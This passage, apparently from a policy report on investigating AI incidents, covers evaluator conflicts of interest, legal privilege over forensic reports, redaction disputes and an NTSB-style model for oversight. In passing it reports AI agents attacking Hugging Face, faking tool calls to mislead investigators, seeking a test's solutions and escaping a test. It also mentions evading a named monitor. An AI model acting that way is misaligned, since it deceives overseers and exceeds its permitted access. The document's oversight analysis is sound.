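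4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The letter appeared on 18 September, the same day as Anthropic's announcement about Accenture. The first condition seems to rule out that arrangement, unless Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is too small to count as "significant" business, for which the letter sets no threshold. METR's unpaid work at OpenAI satisfies the condition on payment, because the credits did not depend on the findings. The fourth condition comes closest to METR's worry about future access, but its examples are lawsuits and loss of funding, so a developer that stopped inviting an evaluator might claim to have met it.

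Some of the signatories would benefit if companies accepted these conditions, because the second would create work for more evaluation organisations. These signatories include three senior people from Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff. Their interest does not make the conditions wrong, and many other signatories are academics.

The signatories cite the forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of terms that others could adopt. AEF-1 is a 19-page set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, with a checklist that evaluators complete. METR says it contributed to the standard, and the forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce. METR and Transluce are both assessors for OpenAI, so people from two of its assessors have a role in setting the rules for assessors. This is common when an industry writes its own standards, and it gives outsiders good reason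 to read them closely.

Section 2.2, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, bars the company that makes the system from having "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. The checklist includes a question on whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors. Evaluators must also disclose any shares a competitor owns in their organisation.

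### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman objects first to the word "simultaneously". An evaluator who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually consider a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

He also points out that section 2.2 covers control by the company under assessment but not by its competitors. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assessed Anthropic without violating that section. The open letter is stricter here, since its signatories oppose any AI company owning or governing an evaluator. Neither text bars a minority stake such as Anthropic's investment in Goodfire.

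Conflicts involving relatives and donors can also go undisclosed. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who has given his shares in an AI company to his sister. Their father invested in the company, and the father's charity funds the evaluation. During the work, the sister offers the evaluator a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this. He adds that AEF-1 allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and does not address how companies could use future access to influence evaluators.

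The only response Bak-Coleman reports is that people involved in the forum directed him to AEF-1 after his first post. One could also reply that the general duty in section 2.4 is wider than the checklist. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks at Anthropic is the disclosure section of METR's own assessment, so METR apparently told readers about them even though the checklist answer was no.

That is to METR's credit, but the checklist is still inadequate. Evaluators under time pressure tend to answer only the questions they are asked, and a reader who sees a column of reassuring answers may look no further. The forum could fix most of these gaps by adding a few questions about the previous four years, current job talks, close relatives, competitors and major donors. But no evaluator can solve the problem of future access alone, because that requires a commitment from the developer or a legal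 right to enter.

Bak-Coleman also used METR's own conflict policy to criticise the wider group. METR's staff are supposed to imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment. This is a good test, but METR applies it to itself, and someone outside the organisation should apply it when the tie is serious.

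### Would strict rules leave enough investigators?

The main argument against strict rules is that few people can do this work. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to understand hacking, how language models behave and how to analyse enormous sets of transcripts. Many people learn these skills at the companies that need investigating. Suppose 50 people could lead such an investigation, 30 of them have worked for a developer in the past four years, and five of the others own shares in one. Excluding all 35 would leave 15 people to cover every company. Those 15 might also be less capable than the people excluded, and an incompetent investigation can mislead readers as badly as a biased one.

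Much of the work needs no experience at an AI company. Forensic examiners can check disk images and custody records, and statisticians can design samples. People with ties to a company can also contribute without deciding the findings. Bak-Coleman describes such a rule at two American heart associations, where experts with a relevant company tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that tie affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI employee could explain how the company trains its models, while someone without such a tie judges its conduct. The person who decides may still defer to the expert, so the report should record who advised on each disputed point.

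The rules can also be strict about ties that are easy to avoid and more flexible about past employment, which an investigator can't undo. An investigator can postpone talks about a job with the developer and sell shares in it, or let somebody else take the case. For past employment, it will often be enough to disclose it and add a colleague without the same history, unless the investigator would have to judge former teammates or systems they helped to build.

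More money could increase the number of investigators over time. The $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest would pay to train many of them, but half of that money would come from Anthropic. Paying for training from a pooled or public fund would avoid this conflict of interest.

### A completed disclosure form

The form below can accompany any investigation report. The answers here cover METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and later dealings up to November 2026. Two questions need signed answers from the investigators, and those rows do not imply that anyone has a conflict.

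| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who did the work on site? | Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research under contract to METR |
| Who chose them? | OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research |
| What did the developer pay? | No fee |
| What else of value did it provide? | About $400,000 in credits, which METR used for the investigation |
| Did any payment depend on the findings? | No; METR took no fee and used the credits to do the analysis |
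| What other dealings does the analyst have with the developer? | Pilot risk assessments; access and tokens for METR's wider work; an embedded assessment that OpenAI announced in November |
| What dealings does it have with competitors? | Pilot assessments with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also provided access and tokens; an agreement in September to investigate Anthropic's incidents |
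| Could the findings reflect on the analyst's earlier work? | Yes; METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had evaluated OpenAI |
| Has any investigator worked for, consulted for or discussed a job with an AI developer in the past four years? | Each investigator to answer and sign; METR's policy is to disclose conflicts it has not mitigated |
| Do the investigators, their close relatives or the organisation's main donors own shares in an AI developer? | Each investigator to answer and sign; METR to answer for its main donors, since it relies on donations |
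| Could the findings affect future access? | Yes; METR wrote that concern about future cooperation affected its drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stood by its conclusions |
| What reduced the conflicts? | METR took no fee, worked with a researcher from another organisation, and disclosed the credits and the pressure on its drafting |
| What would have reduced them further? | A guaranteed right to return, and a second team to recheck the main claims |
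| Which findings are most exposed to the remaining conflicts? | The wording and emphasis of anything about OpenAI's conduct, and whatever METR left out; counts of agents and messages are less exposed because another team could repeat them |

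## Publishing the findings: legal privilege, redaction and editorial control

Even an accurate investigation is of little use to the public if nobody outside the developer can read it. Developers can keep findings private in two main ways. Their lawyers can arrange the investigation so that legal privilege covers it, and their contracts with analysts can give them control over the published text.

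### Why companies hire investigators through lawyers

After a breach, customers and regulators often sue, and a frank technical report can show them what the company did wrong. US law offers two protections against having to disclose such a report. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and it can extend to a consultant who helps a lawyer understand technical facts. The work-product doctrine covers material that a company or its advisers prepare because they expect litigation. Companies therefore often have their outside law firm hire a forensic firm, which reports to the lawyers.

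Neither protection covers the underlying facts. An opponent in court can ask when an intruder got in, or demand the server logs, even if a privileged report discusses both. But the opponent then has to repeat much of the report's analysis, and people who are not suing the company usually cannot demand this information.

### When courts have ordered companies to hand over reports

Capital One, a US bank, already had the forensic firm Mandiant on retainer when an intruder took data on about 106 million people in 2019. The bank then hired a law firm, and the three signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would provide essentially the same services on the same terms but report to the lawyers. Mandiant's report later went to about 50 of the bank's employees, its accountant and four regulators. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were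 suing it. The bank had expected litigation, but the court found that Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report without it, so the work-product doctrine did not apply.

Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores in Pennsylvania, had its lawyers hire the forensic firm Kroll after security alerts in 2019. The stated purpose of Kroll's contract was to find out whether sensitive data had been compromised, and a company representative testified that Kroll would have done the work whether or not anyone sued. In 2021 a federal court rejected Rutter's claims of work-product protection and attorney-client privilege. It reasoned that Rutter's could not have been preparing for litigation over a breach it did not yet know had happened, and that Kroll had supplied facts, not legal advice.

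Australian courts decide whether a document is privileged by asking whether its dominant purpose was legal advice or litigation. Optus, a telecoms company, lost data on nearly 10 million customers in September 2022. It announced that Deloitte would carry out an independent review to establish what had happened and help prevent a repeat. Its lawyers formally engaged Deloitte more than two weeks later. The announcement, which was meant to reassure the public, counted against Optus in 2023, when the Federal Court ruled that the company had not shown that the legal purpose was dominant. A full bench rejected Optus's challenge in May 2024.

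Later decisions have also mostly rejected claims of privilege. In 2023 a federal court in Washington state ordered McMenamins, a pub and hotel chain, to produce a forensic report that its lawyers had commissioned after a ransomware attack. In 2024 an Ontario court rejected the argument of LifeLabs, a medical testing company, that facts about its breach were privileged because they appeared in material prepared for its lawyers. In 2025 Australia's Federal Court ordered the health insurer Medibank to hand over three Deloitte reports, although it upheld privilege over some documents from other technical consultants.

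If a court rejects a company's claim that a report is privileged, the report goes to the opposing lawyers, often under a court order that keeps it confidential. Readers who want to check an AI developer's findings therefore cannot count on a lawsuit to make them public.

These rulings also make it hard to predict whether CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI would be privileged. The task OpenAI announced for the firm resembles the one Optus announced for Deloitte, but CrowdStrike also assisted OpenAI's lawyers. A US court would probably ask whether CrowdStrike would have produced similar work without the threat of litigation. The answer depends on contracts and documents that OpenAI has not published.

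### The two-track method

Lawyers often recommend two separate inquiries so that the company does not lose privilege over everything. One team establishes the facts so that the company can repair its systems and answer regulators. Opponents in court can obtain this team's report. A second team works only for the lawyers and helps them assess the company's liability.

Running two separate investigations worked for Target, a US retailer, after criminals stole its customers' card data in 2013. Verizon supplied one team to investigate for the card companies and another to help Target's lawyers, and the teams did not share their work. In 2015 a federal court in Minnesota protected most of the material from the lawyers' team from disclosure. The customers suing Target could still learn how the breach had happened from the card companies' investigation.

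Clark Hill, a US law firm, made the same argument and lost. In 2017 hackers broke into the firm and published information about one of its clients, the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui, who sued. Clark Hill said its usual security contractor, eSentire, had carried out the ordinary investigation, while Duff & Phelps had worked for its lawyers. But it could not show that eSentire had produced comparable findings, and it had told the court that its understanding of the attack came solely from its lawyers and the consultants they had hired. It had also shared the Duff & Phelps report with its IT staff and the FBI. In 2021 the judge read the report, found pages of advice on improving security and ordered the firm to hand it over.

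Courts are thus likely to reject a privilege claim over the second track when the first is empty. A reviewer told that a developer used two tracks should ask for the factual team's report and check that it answers the main questions. It also helps to know when the lawyers became involved and whether the analysts' tasks changed at that point, which they hardly did in the Capital One case.

### How privilege changes the investigation

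Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told forensic firms not to put recommendations in writing, or not to write a final report at all. Lawyers also restricted direct contact between the investigators and the client's staff and limited who could read the conclusions. Some lawyers preferred forensic firms that did not already know the client's network, because a court might treat a regular supplier's work as ordinary business and therefore not privileged.

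Each precaution makes sense given the rulings. Capital One had sent its report to 50 employees, and Clark Hill's report had contained security advice. But the precautions also keep the findings from the engineers who have to fix the systems, and they leave insurers with little information about which defences work. Interviews of this kind are good evidence that lawyers take these precautions and of their reasons, but they cannot show how often lawyers do so.

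The study may help explain why OpenAI's report includes so little about what CrowdStrike did, although nothing public confirms that lawyers limited the description. An oral briefing is nearly useless to an independent reviewer because nobody can later compare it with the evidence. If the lawyers will not release a report, the reviewer can ask the forensic firm for a factual record of its tests, without legal opinions or advice.

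Lawyers fairly argue that people may be less willing to tell them about a mistake if the other side in a lawsuit can read the conversation, and that the company then gets worse advice. That justifies keeping the advice confidential, but the company can still commission a separate factual inquiry. A law could limit the use of technical reports in lawsuits whether or not a lawyer ordered them, which would give companies less reason to run the whole investigation through their lawyers. Until such a law exists, a developer that wants a publishable report should have its board commission it directly and accept that opponents may quote it.

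### Three powers over a draft

Contracts often give a developer the right to "review" or "approve" a report, and these words can cover three different powers. Suppose a draft contains this sentence: "Staff dismissed an alert from the Heron monitor for nine hours because an engineer wrongly assumed that the traffic was part of a test."

The developer may ask for a factual correction by pointing out that the logs show seven hours, and the reviewer should make it if the logs support it. The developer may also ask to redact the name Heron, because an attacker could use it to work out which monitor to evade. This redaction leaves the finding intact. But if the developer can insist on changing "dismissed" to "assessed" or moving the sentence to an appendix, it has editorial control.

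A right to redact can become editorial control if the contract defines it too broadly. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Almost everything that outsiders learn in an incident investigation is non-public, so OpenAI could in theory have removed most of METR's findings without claiming a right to rewrite its conclusions. OpenAI's restraint was partly voluntary, but heavy redaction would also have been embarrassing because METR could tell readers about important removals. A safer contract lists the kinds of detail that the developer may remove and does not let it remove findings about its own conduct.

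A developer's comments are harder to classify. After OpenAI's feedback, METR corrected its report and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR had the final say, so OpenAI did not have editorial control. If METR had published OpenAI's comments, readers could have judged whether the feedback softened the report.

### Redactions in METR's Hugging Face report

METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets and used angle brackets where it was unsure what the agent had meant.

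A reader can therefore tell which words are the agent's own, but cannot check METR's paraphrases. This matters most for motive, where a single word may determine whether a reader concludes that the agent knew it was doing harm. OpenAI may have set a limit because competitors can train their own models on another model's reasoning, but a few dozen more short extracts probably would not have helped competitors much.

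OpenAI also removed some figures, parts of certain agents' names, and some context about how the main model had been trained and used. METR marked these removals where they occurred. METR left out some search terms because they named other companies' services that nobody had publicly linked to the incident. Those companies had not agreed to the investigation, so they had a stronger claim to privacy than OpenAI did.

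In a redaction summary statement at the top of the report, METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." METR had seen the material before OpenAI removed anything, so readers have good reason to believe that METR knew of no unmarked removal that would have changed its answers. The statement is valuable because readers could not check this themselves.

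The statement gives much less assurance about other questions. METR judged what was "important" by reference to its own conclusions on seven agreed questions. A removed detail about staff decisions could matter a great deal to a court or a victim without affecting any of those conclusions. The statement also does not cover records that OpenAI never gave METR, or changes of emphasis that METR accepted. Readers still cannot check the findings for themselves, because they have to trust METR's account of the hidden evidence.

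METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* disclosed that companies had removed a number of interesting details supporting its key claims, without this leading to a warning in the summary, a "qualified" statement or a note elsewhere in the text. METR had also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.

### When the statement is a warning

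On 5 November METR published two reports about Anthropic that show the difference between an ordinary statement about redactions and a qualified one. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR stated that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. The review included a finding unwelcome to Anthropic, that models from mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

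The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), contained a much stronger warning. METR said it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, which makes the loss more serious because another expert might have interpreted it differently.

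Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the decision in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is reasonable for training methods, but it would rarely justify hiding how an agent escaped from a test or how long staff took to respond.

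### Having someone judge the redactions

An outsider can also assess the removals themselves. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the full and redacted versions of its own report and asked METR to comment publicly on four points:

1. What kind of information had Anthropic removed, and how much?
2. Did METR agree with the stated reasons?
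3. Did the removals strike a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's interest in transparency?
4. Did any removal matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

METR found that the redactions were relatively small and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. They covered technical matters such as how the company filtered training data and how its models differed. METR agreed that all of them concerned possible misuse or commercially sensitive information, and judged the balance reasonable. It asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence about how much more capable its newer models were. Anthropic added a description of the evidence it had shared, but not the figures.

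METR considered those figures the only removed material that mattered to its assessment, but still thought Anthropic was right to withhold them. Because a justified redaction can still remove important material, readers need to know both whether it was justified and whether it mattered. The summary statement in the Hugging Face report addresses the importance of the removals but does not cover whether each one was justified.

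The labels on redactions also need checking. In its review of a later sabotage report, METR (2026) examined five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, though it agreed that the text was commercially sensitive. METR suggested changing the label on the fifth from "public safety" to "public safety and operational security". These corrections matter because vague labels make it easier to hide embarrassing facts for reasons that sound legitimate.

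A review of redactions covers only text that somebody wrote and then removed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered an Anthropic report that had no redactions. The report still relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out. A developer could avoid redactions by omitting sensitive facts from the first draft, so a reviewer should ask which evidence supports each claim and whether readers can see it.

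Someone other than the investigator who wrote the report should judge whether redactions have damaged it. In the Hugging Face case, METR both wrote the report and judged the redactions, so admitting that a removal had damaged the report would have meant criticising its own publication. A second organisation with access to the redacted and unredacted versions could check the redactions in a few days.

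Publishing a full transcript lets readers check more for themselves. With the Mythos 5 transcript that Anthropic released, they can read the text around a quotation and look for evidence that the company overlooked, which they cannot do with thirty short extracts. The release also suggests that publishing a model's reasoning is sometimes commercially tolerable. But Anthropic chose which run to release, though it was fairly brave to choose the one that worried it most.

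### What the companies have promised since September

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Constantin reported that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before publication.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

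Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with had control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it asked only for confidential information to be redacted, not for approval of the full text, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. The account of the talks comes from unnamed sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms that it wanted approval in some cases.

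On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, privileged material and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may explain the nature of a removal and say publicly whether it was justified.

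Other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News describes three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest so far. Those in the middle tier can publish without approval but receive less information. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Requiring permission gives a company complete control over publication, because it can reject a whole report to avoid one paragraph.

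In November OpenAI published protocols that include rules on disputes and disclosure periods. The assessors' announcements give more detail. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi, prohibit redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

| Agreement | What the developer may block or remove | What the evaluator may tell readers |
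|---|---|---|
| METR and OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Any non-public information | Whether important information is missing |
| METR and Anthropic, November reports | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| METR and Anthropic, access announced in October | Limited categories, including customer data and privileged material | The nature of each removal, and whether METR agrees with it |
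| SecureBio and Anthropic | The whole report | Not announced |
| Transluce and OpenAI | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR has two agreements with Anthropic. McCandlish said that the work behind the November reports began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The heavy redactions in those reports therefore do not show that Anthropic broke its October promise. METR's first incident report under the new terms will be a better test of whether Anthropic keeps that promise.

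Transluce's restriction on internal-only models would be especially damaging in an incident investigation. Under it, METR could have published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol but almost nothing about the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The full findings would have gone to the OpenAI Foundation's board committee, but not to Hugging Face or the public.

### How much secrecy security requires

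Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for limits on what evaluators publish. Some safety information could help malicious actors, and other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators see this material but publish evidence and reasoned conclusions instead of everything they have seen.

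Incident reports contain some dangerous details. Working attack code or a description of an unpatched flaw could help someone repeat the intrusion, and a precise account of how agents faked their tool calls could help other attackers mislead investigators. But readers can assess what went wrong without most of these details. A report can state that agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a package server, and when the server's maker fixed the flaw, without printing the commands the agents used.

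Explaining how a security flaw worked is often much less dangerous once users have installed a patch. Security redactions should therefore have an expiry date, after which the developer must either release the text or give a new reason for withholding it.

Commercial secrets are harder to redact because they can also be evidence. A source told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, if training rewarded agents for obeying strangers' requests, the reward formula may be both a trade secret and part of the cause. The report could describe the reward's effect without giving the formula.

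The companies also worry that embedded evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Reuters reported that they had discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Evaluators also have their own safeguards. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts who can see the most sensitive material. The risk that individuals will leak secrets is a reason to control access to those secrets, but not to control a report's conclusions.

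### A procedure for disputes

Informal negotiation worked reasonably well for METR at OpenAI, where the two sides usually agreed on how to describe a redaction. It may not work when the findings are worse or the parties trust each other less. Transluce can appeal redactions to OpenAI and its foundation, but not to anyone outside them. The procedure below adds an outsider and a deadline. The specific time limits are suggestions.

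1. The reviewer sends the draft to the developer and fixes a publication date 15 working days later.
2. Within five working days, the developer returns three separate lists: factual corrections with evidence, requested redactions, and other comments. For each redaction it states in writing which ground in the contract applies and what harm publication would cause.
3. The reviewer replies within three working days. It corrects proven errors and decides freely what to do with the comments. For each redaction it accepts the request, proposes a safer wording or refuses.
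4. A neutral expert decides any remaining dispute about dangerous details within five working days. Both sides choose this person when they sign the contract, and the developer cannot dismiss them. The expert may approve a removal or substitute wording, but may not change a finding.
5. If a dispute about commercial secrets remains, the developer may black out the exact words, but not the conclusion that relies on them. The reviewer may publish its objection.
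6. The report comes out on the agreed date. If an unpatched flaw needs more time, only the passage about that flaw waits, and the reviewer announces when it will appear.
7. The report includes a public note of the redactions, their grounds, the findings they affect and any unresolved disagreement. The reviewer and the board each keep the full version, and the note gives its hash.

In the invented example above, the developer might argue that the whole sentence about the alert would reveal how its security team works. The expert would probably let it remove only the name Heron, because the delay and the engineer's mistake would be of little use to an attacker. If the developer still objected to the word "dismissed", it could publish a reply.

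A public note for such a report might read: "The company requested 14 redactions. We accepted eight and replaced four with summaries. The neutral expert approved one that we had opposed. We also opposed the last, which concerns training, because readers need that information to judge our sixth finding." Even a note this short gives readers much more information than an assurance that nothing important is missing.

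Fifteen working days is probably enough time even during a crisis. METR published its Hugging Face report ten days after its last day at OpenAI, and that included negotiating the redactions. Choosing the neutral expert will probably take longer than resolving most disputes, so the parties need to do it before an incident.

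## Investigations ordered or run by public authorities

Every protection in a contract depends on the developer's agreement, but a public authority with the right powers can act without it. The authority can order the developer to produce records and its staff to testify, penalise anyone who destroys evidence, choose its own questions and publish findings the developer dislikes.

Few authorities have all of these powers and the skills to use them. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who wrote in September 2026 that no US government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had examined its own systems, but as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had examined OpenAI's side without OpenAI's consent.

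Under general US law, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must keep the relevant records. If it deletes electronic records to keep them from an opponent, a federal court can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. But these rules mostly penalise destruction after it has happened. They do not specifically require responders to copy a server before rebuilding it, and an invited reviewer cannot enforce them.

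### How US accident investigators use the manufacturer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US federal agency that investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It cannot employ specialists on every aircraft, so it borrows them from the manufacturer, the airline and other organizations, which it calls parties to the investigation.

1. The NTSB puts one of its own investigators in charge and chooses the parties. By law, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, takes part in every aviation case. As NTSB (2024) explains in its guidance, the board chooses all the other parties for the expertise it needs.
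2. Each party names a coordinator and sends technical staff. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, nobody in a legal or litigation position may take part.
3. The participants sign a form. In it, NTSB requires them to withhold nothing relevant, and it can remove a party that disobeys its instructions.
4. Specialist groups collect the evidence. The parties' staff work in these groups but report to the NTSB.
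5. The head of each group writes a factual report. The parties check its accuracy, and the NTSB places it in a public file called the docket.
6. The NTSB analyses the facts without the parties. They may submit their own proposed findings, which also go into the docket.
7. The board's members discuss the final report at a public meeting in Washington. They determine the probable cause and issue safety recommendations.

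A manufacturer can correct a wrong time or part number but cannot edit the investigating board's explanation of the accident. If it disagrees, anyone can compare its explanation with the board's.

Under NTSB regulations, investigators can inspect and copy relevant records and question people who know about the accident, and the board can issue subpoenas enforceable in federal court. If a party submits findings from its own internal review that contain privileged information, the regulation adopted in NTSB (2017) requires the party to mark the privileged passages. The board then decides whether the investigation requires publishing them.

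In return, the companies get some protection. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process*, a guide for operators, says that these investigations have no opposing sides and do not determine liability or blame. US law also keeps the board's final reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can admit the factual reports.

### What would carry over to AI developers

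If the Hugging Face attack had been investigated this way, OpenAI's engineers would have explained the logs and helped with the searches. Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal would also have sent specialists, and each company would have checked the same factual report. They would probably have noticed that OpenAI and Hugging Face gave different times for when activity began on the Modal customer's machine, and could have resolved the difference before publication. OpenAI could still have argued that its agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but the docket would have included the evidence about the scorer alongside that argument.

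The threat of being removed from an investigation would be much weaker for an AI developer than for an aircraft manufacturer. Manufacturers want to participate partly because, as the NTSB points out, parties get the information they need to start fixing a fault quickly. The NTSB controls the wreckage after a crash, so a manufacturer removed from the investigation also loses access to that evidence. An AI developer already has the logs, the transcripts and the model, so it would lose little. An accident board for AI would therefore need to rely more on subpoenas and fines, and to take its own copies of the evidence early.

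The evidence is also less standardised. Regulators require airliners to carry crash-survivable flight recorders and specify what the recorders must store. No comparable US rule specifies what a developer must record about its agents. Wreckage can stay in a hangar for months, whereas a developer needs its servers back within days. A public docket would also need more redactions than in most aviation cases, because transcripts can contain working attack code.

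Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony. To protect developers, they would let the body investigate only after a clear trigger, limit each investigation to the incident, shield some confidential information by law and give one agency priority over the others. A trigger based on deaths or heavy financial losses would exclude the Medicare breach and probably all four of Anthropic's incidents. A trigger based on an agent's unauthorised access to somebody else's system would include them, but the body would then need a way to choose among many small cases, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations.

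### Microsoft's explanation for a stolen key

The nearest US equivalent of the NTSB for computer intrusions was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created under a 2021 executive order. Its members came from government and industry, and it had no power to compel evidence.

The board's best-known inquiry concerned Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China read email at 22 organisations and in about 500 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the hackers got in by forging login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. State Department staff discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed, through an alert they had written for a log of mailbox access. Microsoft supplied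 that log only to customers who paid for a premium service.

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had obtained the key and assigned teams to them. On 6 September 2023 it reported that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that the crash dump, an automatic copy of the system's memory, had contained the key. It said the dump had then moved to a less secure network, where hackers using an engineer's stolen account could reach it. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft but called this the most probable route.

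Splitting the explanation into separate claims shows how uneven the support for it was:

| Claim | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Hackers got into Microsoft's network in 2021 through an engineer's account | Microsoft reported this intrusion to the board, but had no specific evidence connecting it to the one in 2023 |
| A crash dump could have contained a key and left the secure system | Microsoft considered this technically possible |
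| A crash dump did contain the 2016 key | Microsoft had found no such dump |
| The hackers took the key from the dump | Microsoft had no logs or other evidence of this |

Microsoft realised soon after publishing that it had never found the dump, and it told the board in November 2023. But it left the public explanation unchanged and told the board that the errors were "not material". When the board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal legally privileged information. It published a correction on 12 March 2024, more than six months after the original post and eight days before the date on the board's report. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the secure system by mistake and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account.

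The board disagreed that the errors were immaterial. Customers who believed the September explanation could assume that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. Because the cause was still unknown, the flaw might remain, and the hackers might have taken other keys.

The board discovered the error without reconstructing the theft, by asking what evidence Microsoft had for the explanation. It then kept asking when the company would correct it. It also interviewed 20 organisations, including other cloud providers, and learned that they had security controls that Microsoft lacked. An independent reviewer can treat an AI developer's report the same way, by asking for the file, log or transcript behind each step of a causal explanation. The reviewer's list of claims needs separate rows for what could have happened and what did happen.

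Nobody established how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft did not have the logs that might have shown it. It was also unclear when the intrusion began, since Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. A subpoena could not have recovered those records. The case doesn't show how the board would have dealt with an uncooperative company, because the board found that Microsoft had cooperated fully. The board's main leverage was probably its coming report, in which it could tell customers about the uncorrected post.

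The board also had possible conflicts of interest. Its deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security, though he left the firm in 2020.

The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes the department's stated reason, "eliminating the misuse of resources". The department's AI Safety and Security Board lost its members at the same time, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). MeriTalk reported that the nominee for deputy secretary promised to bring the review board back "at the right time". In May, Senator Mark Warner's office (2025) published a letter in which senators asked the department to restore the board. Arnold and Llerena's account of the gap in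 September 2026 suggests that nothing had replaced the board.

Two earlier proposals would help anyone designing a successor. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) recommended establishing the board by law, partly to protect it from political changes. Lawfare warned that a skilled support team is hard to maintain if it has nothing to do between incidents. NTSB staff use that time to study trends and check whether companies have followed earlier recommendations.

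### What the law requires after an AI incident

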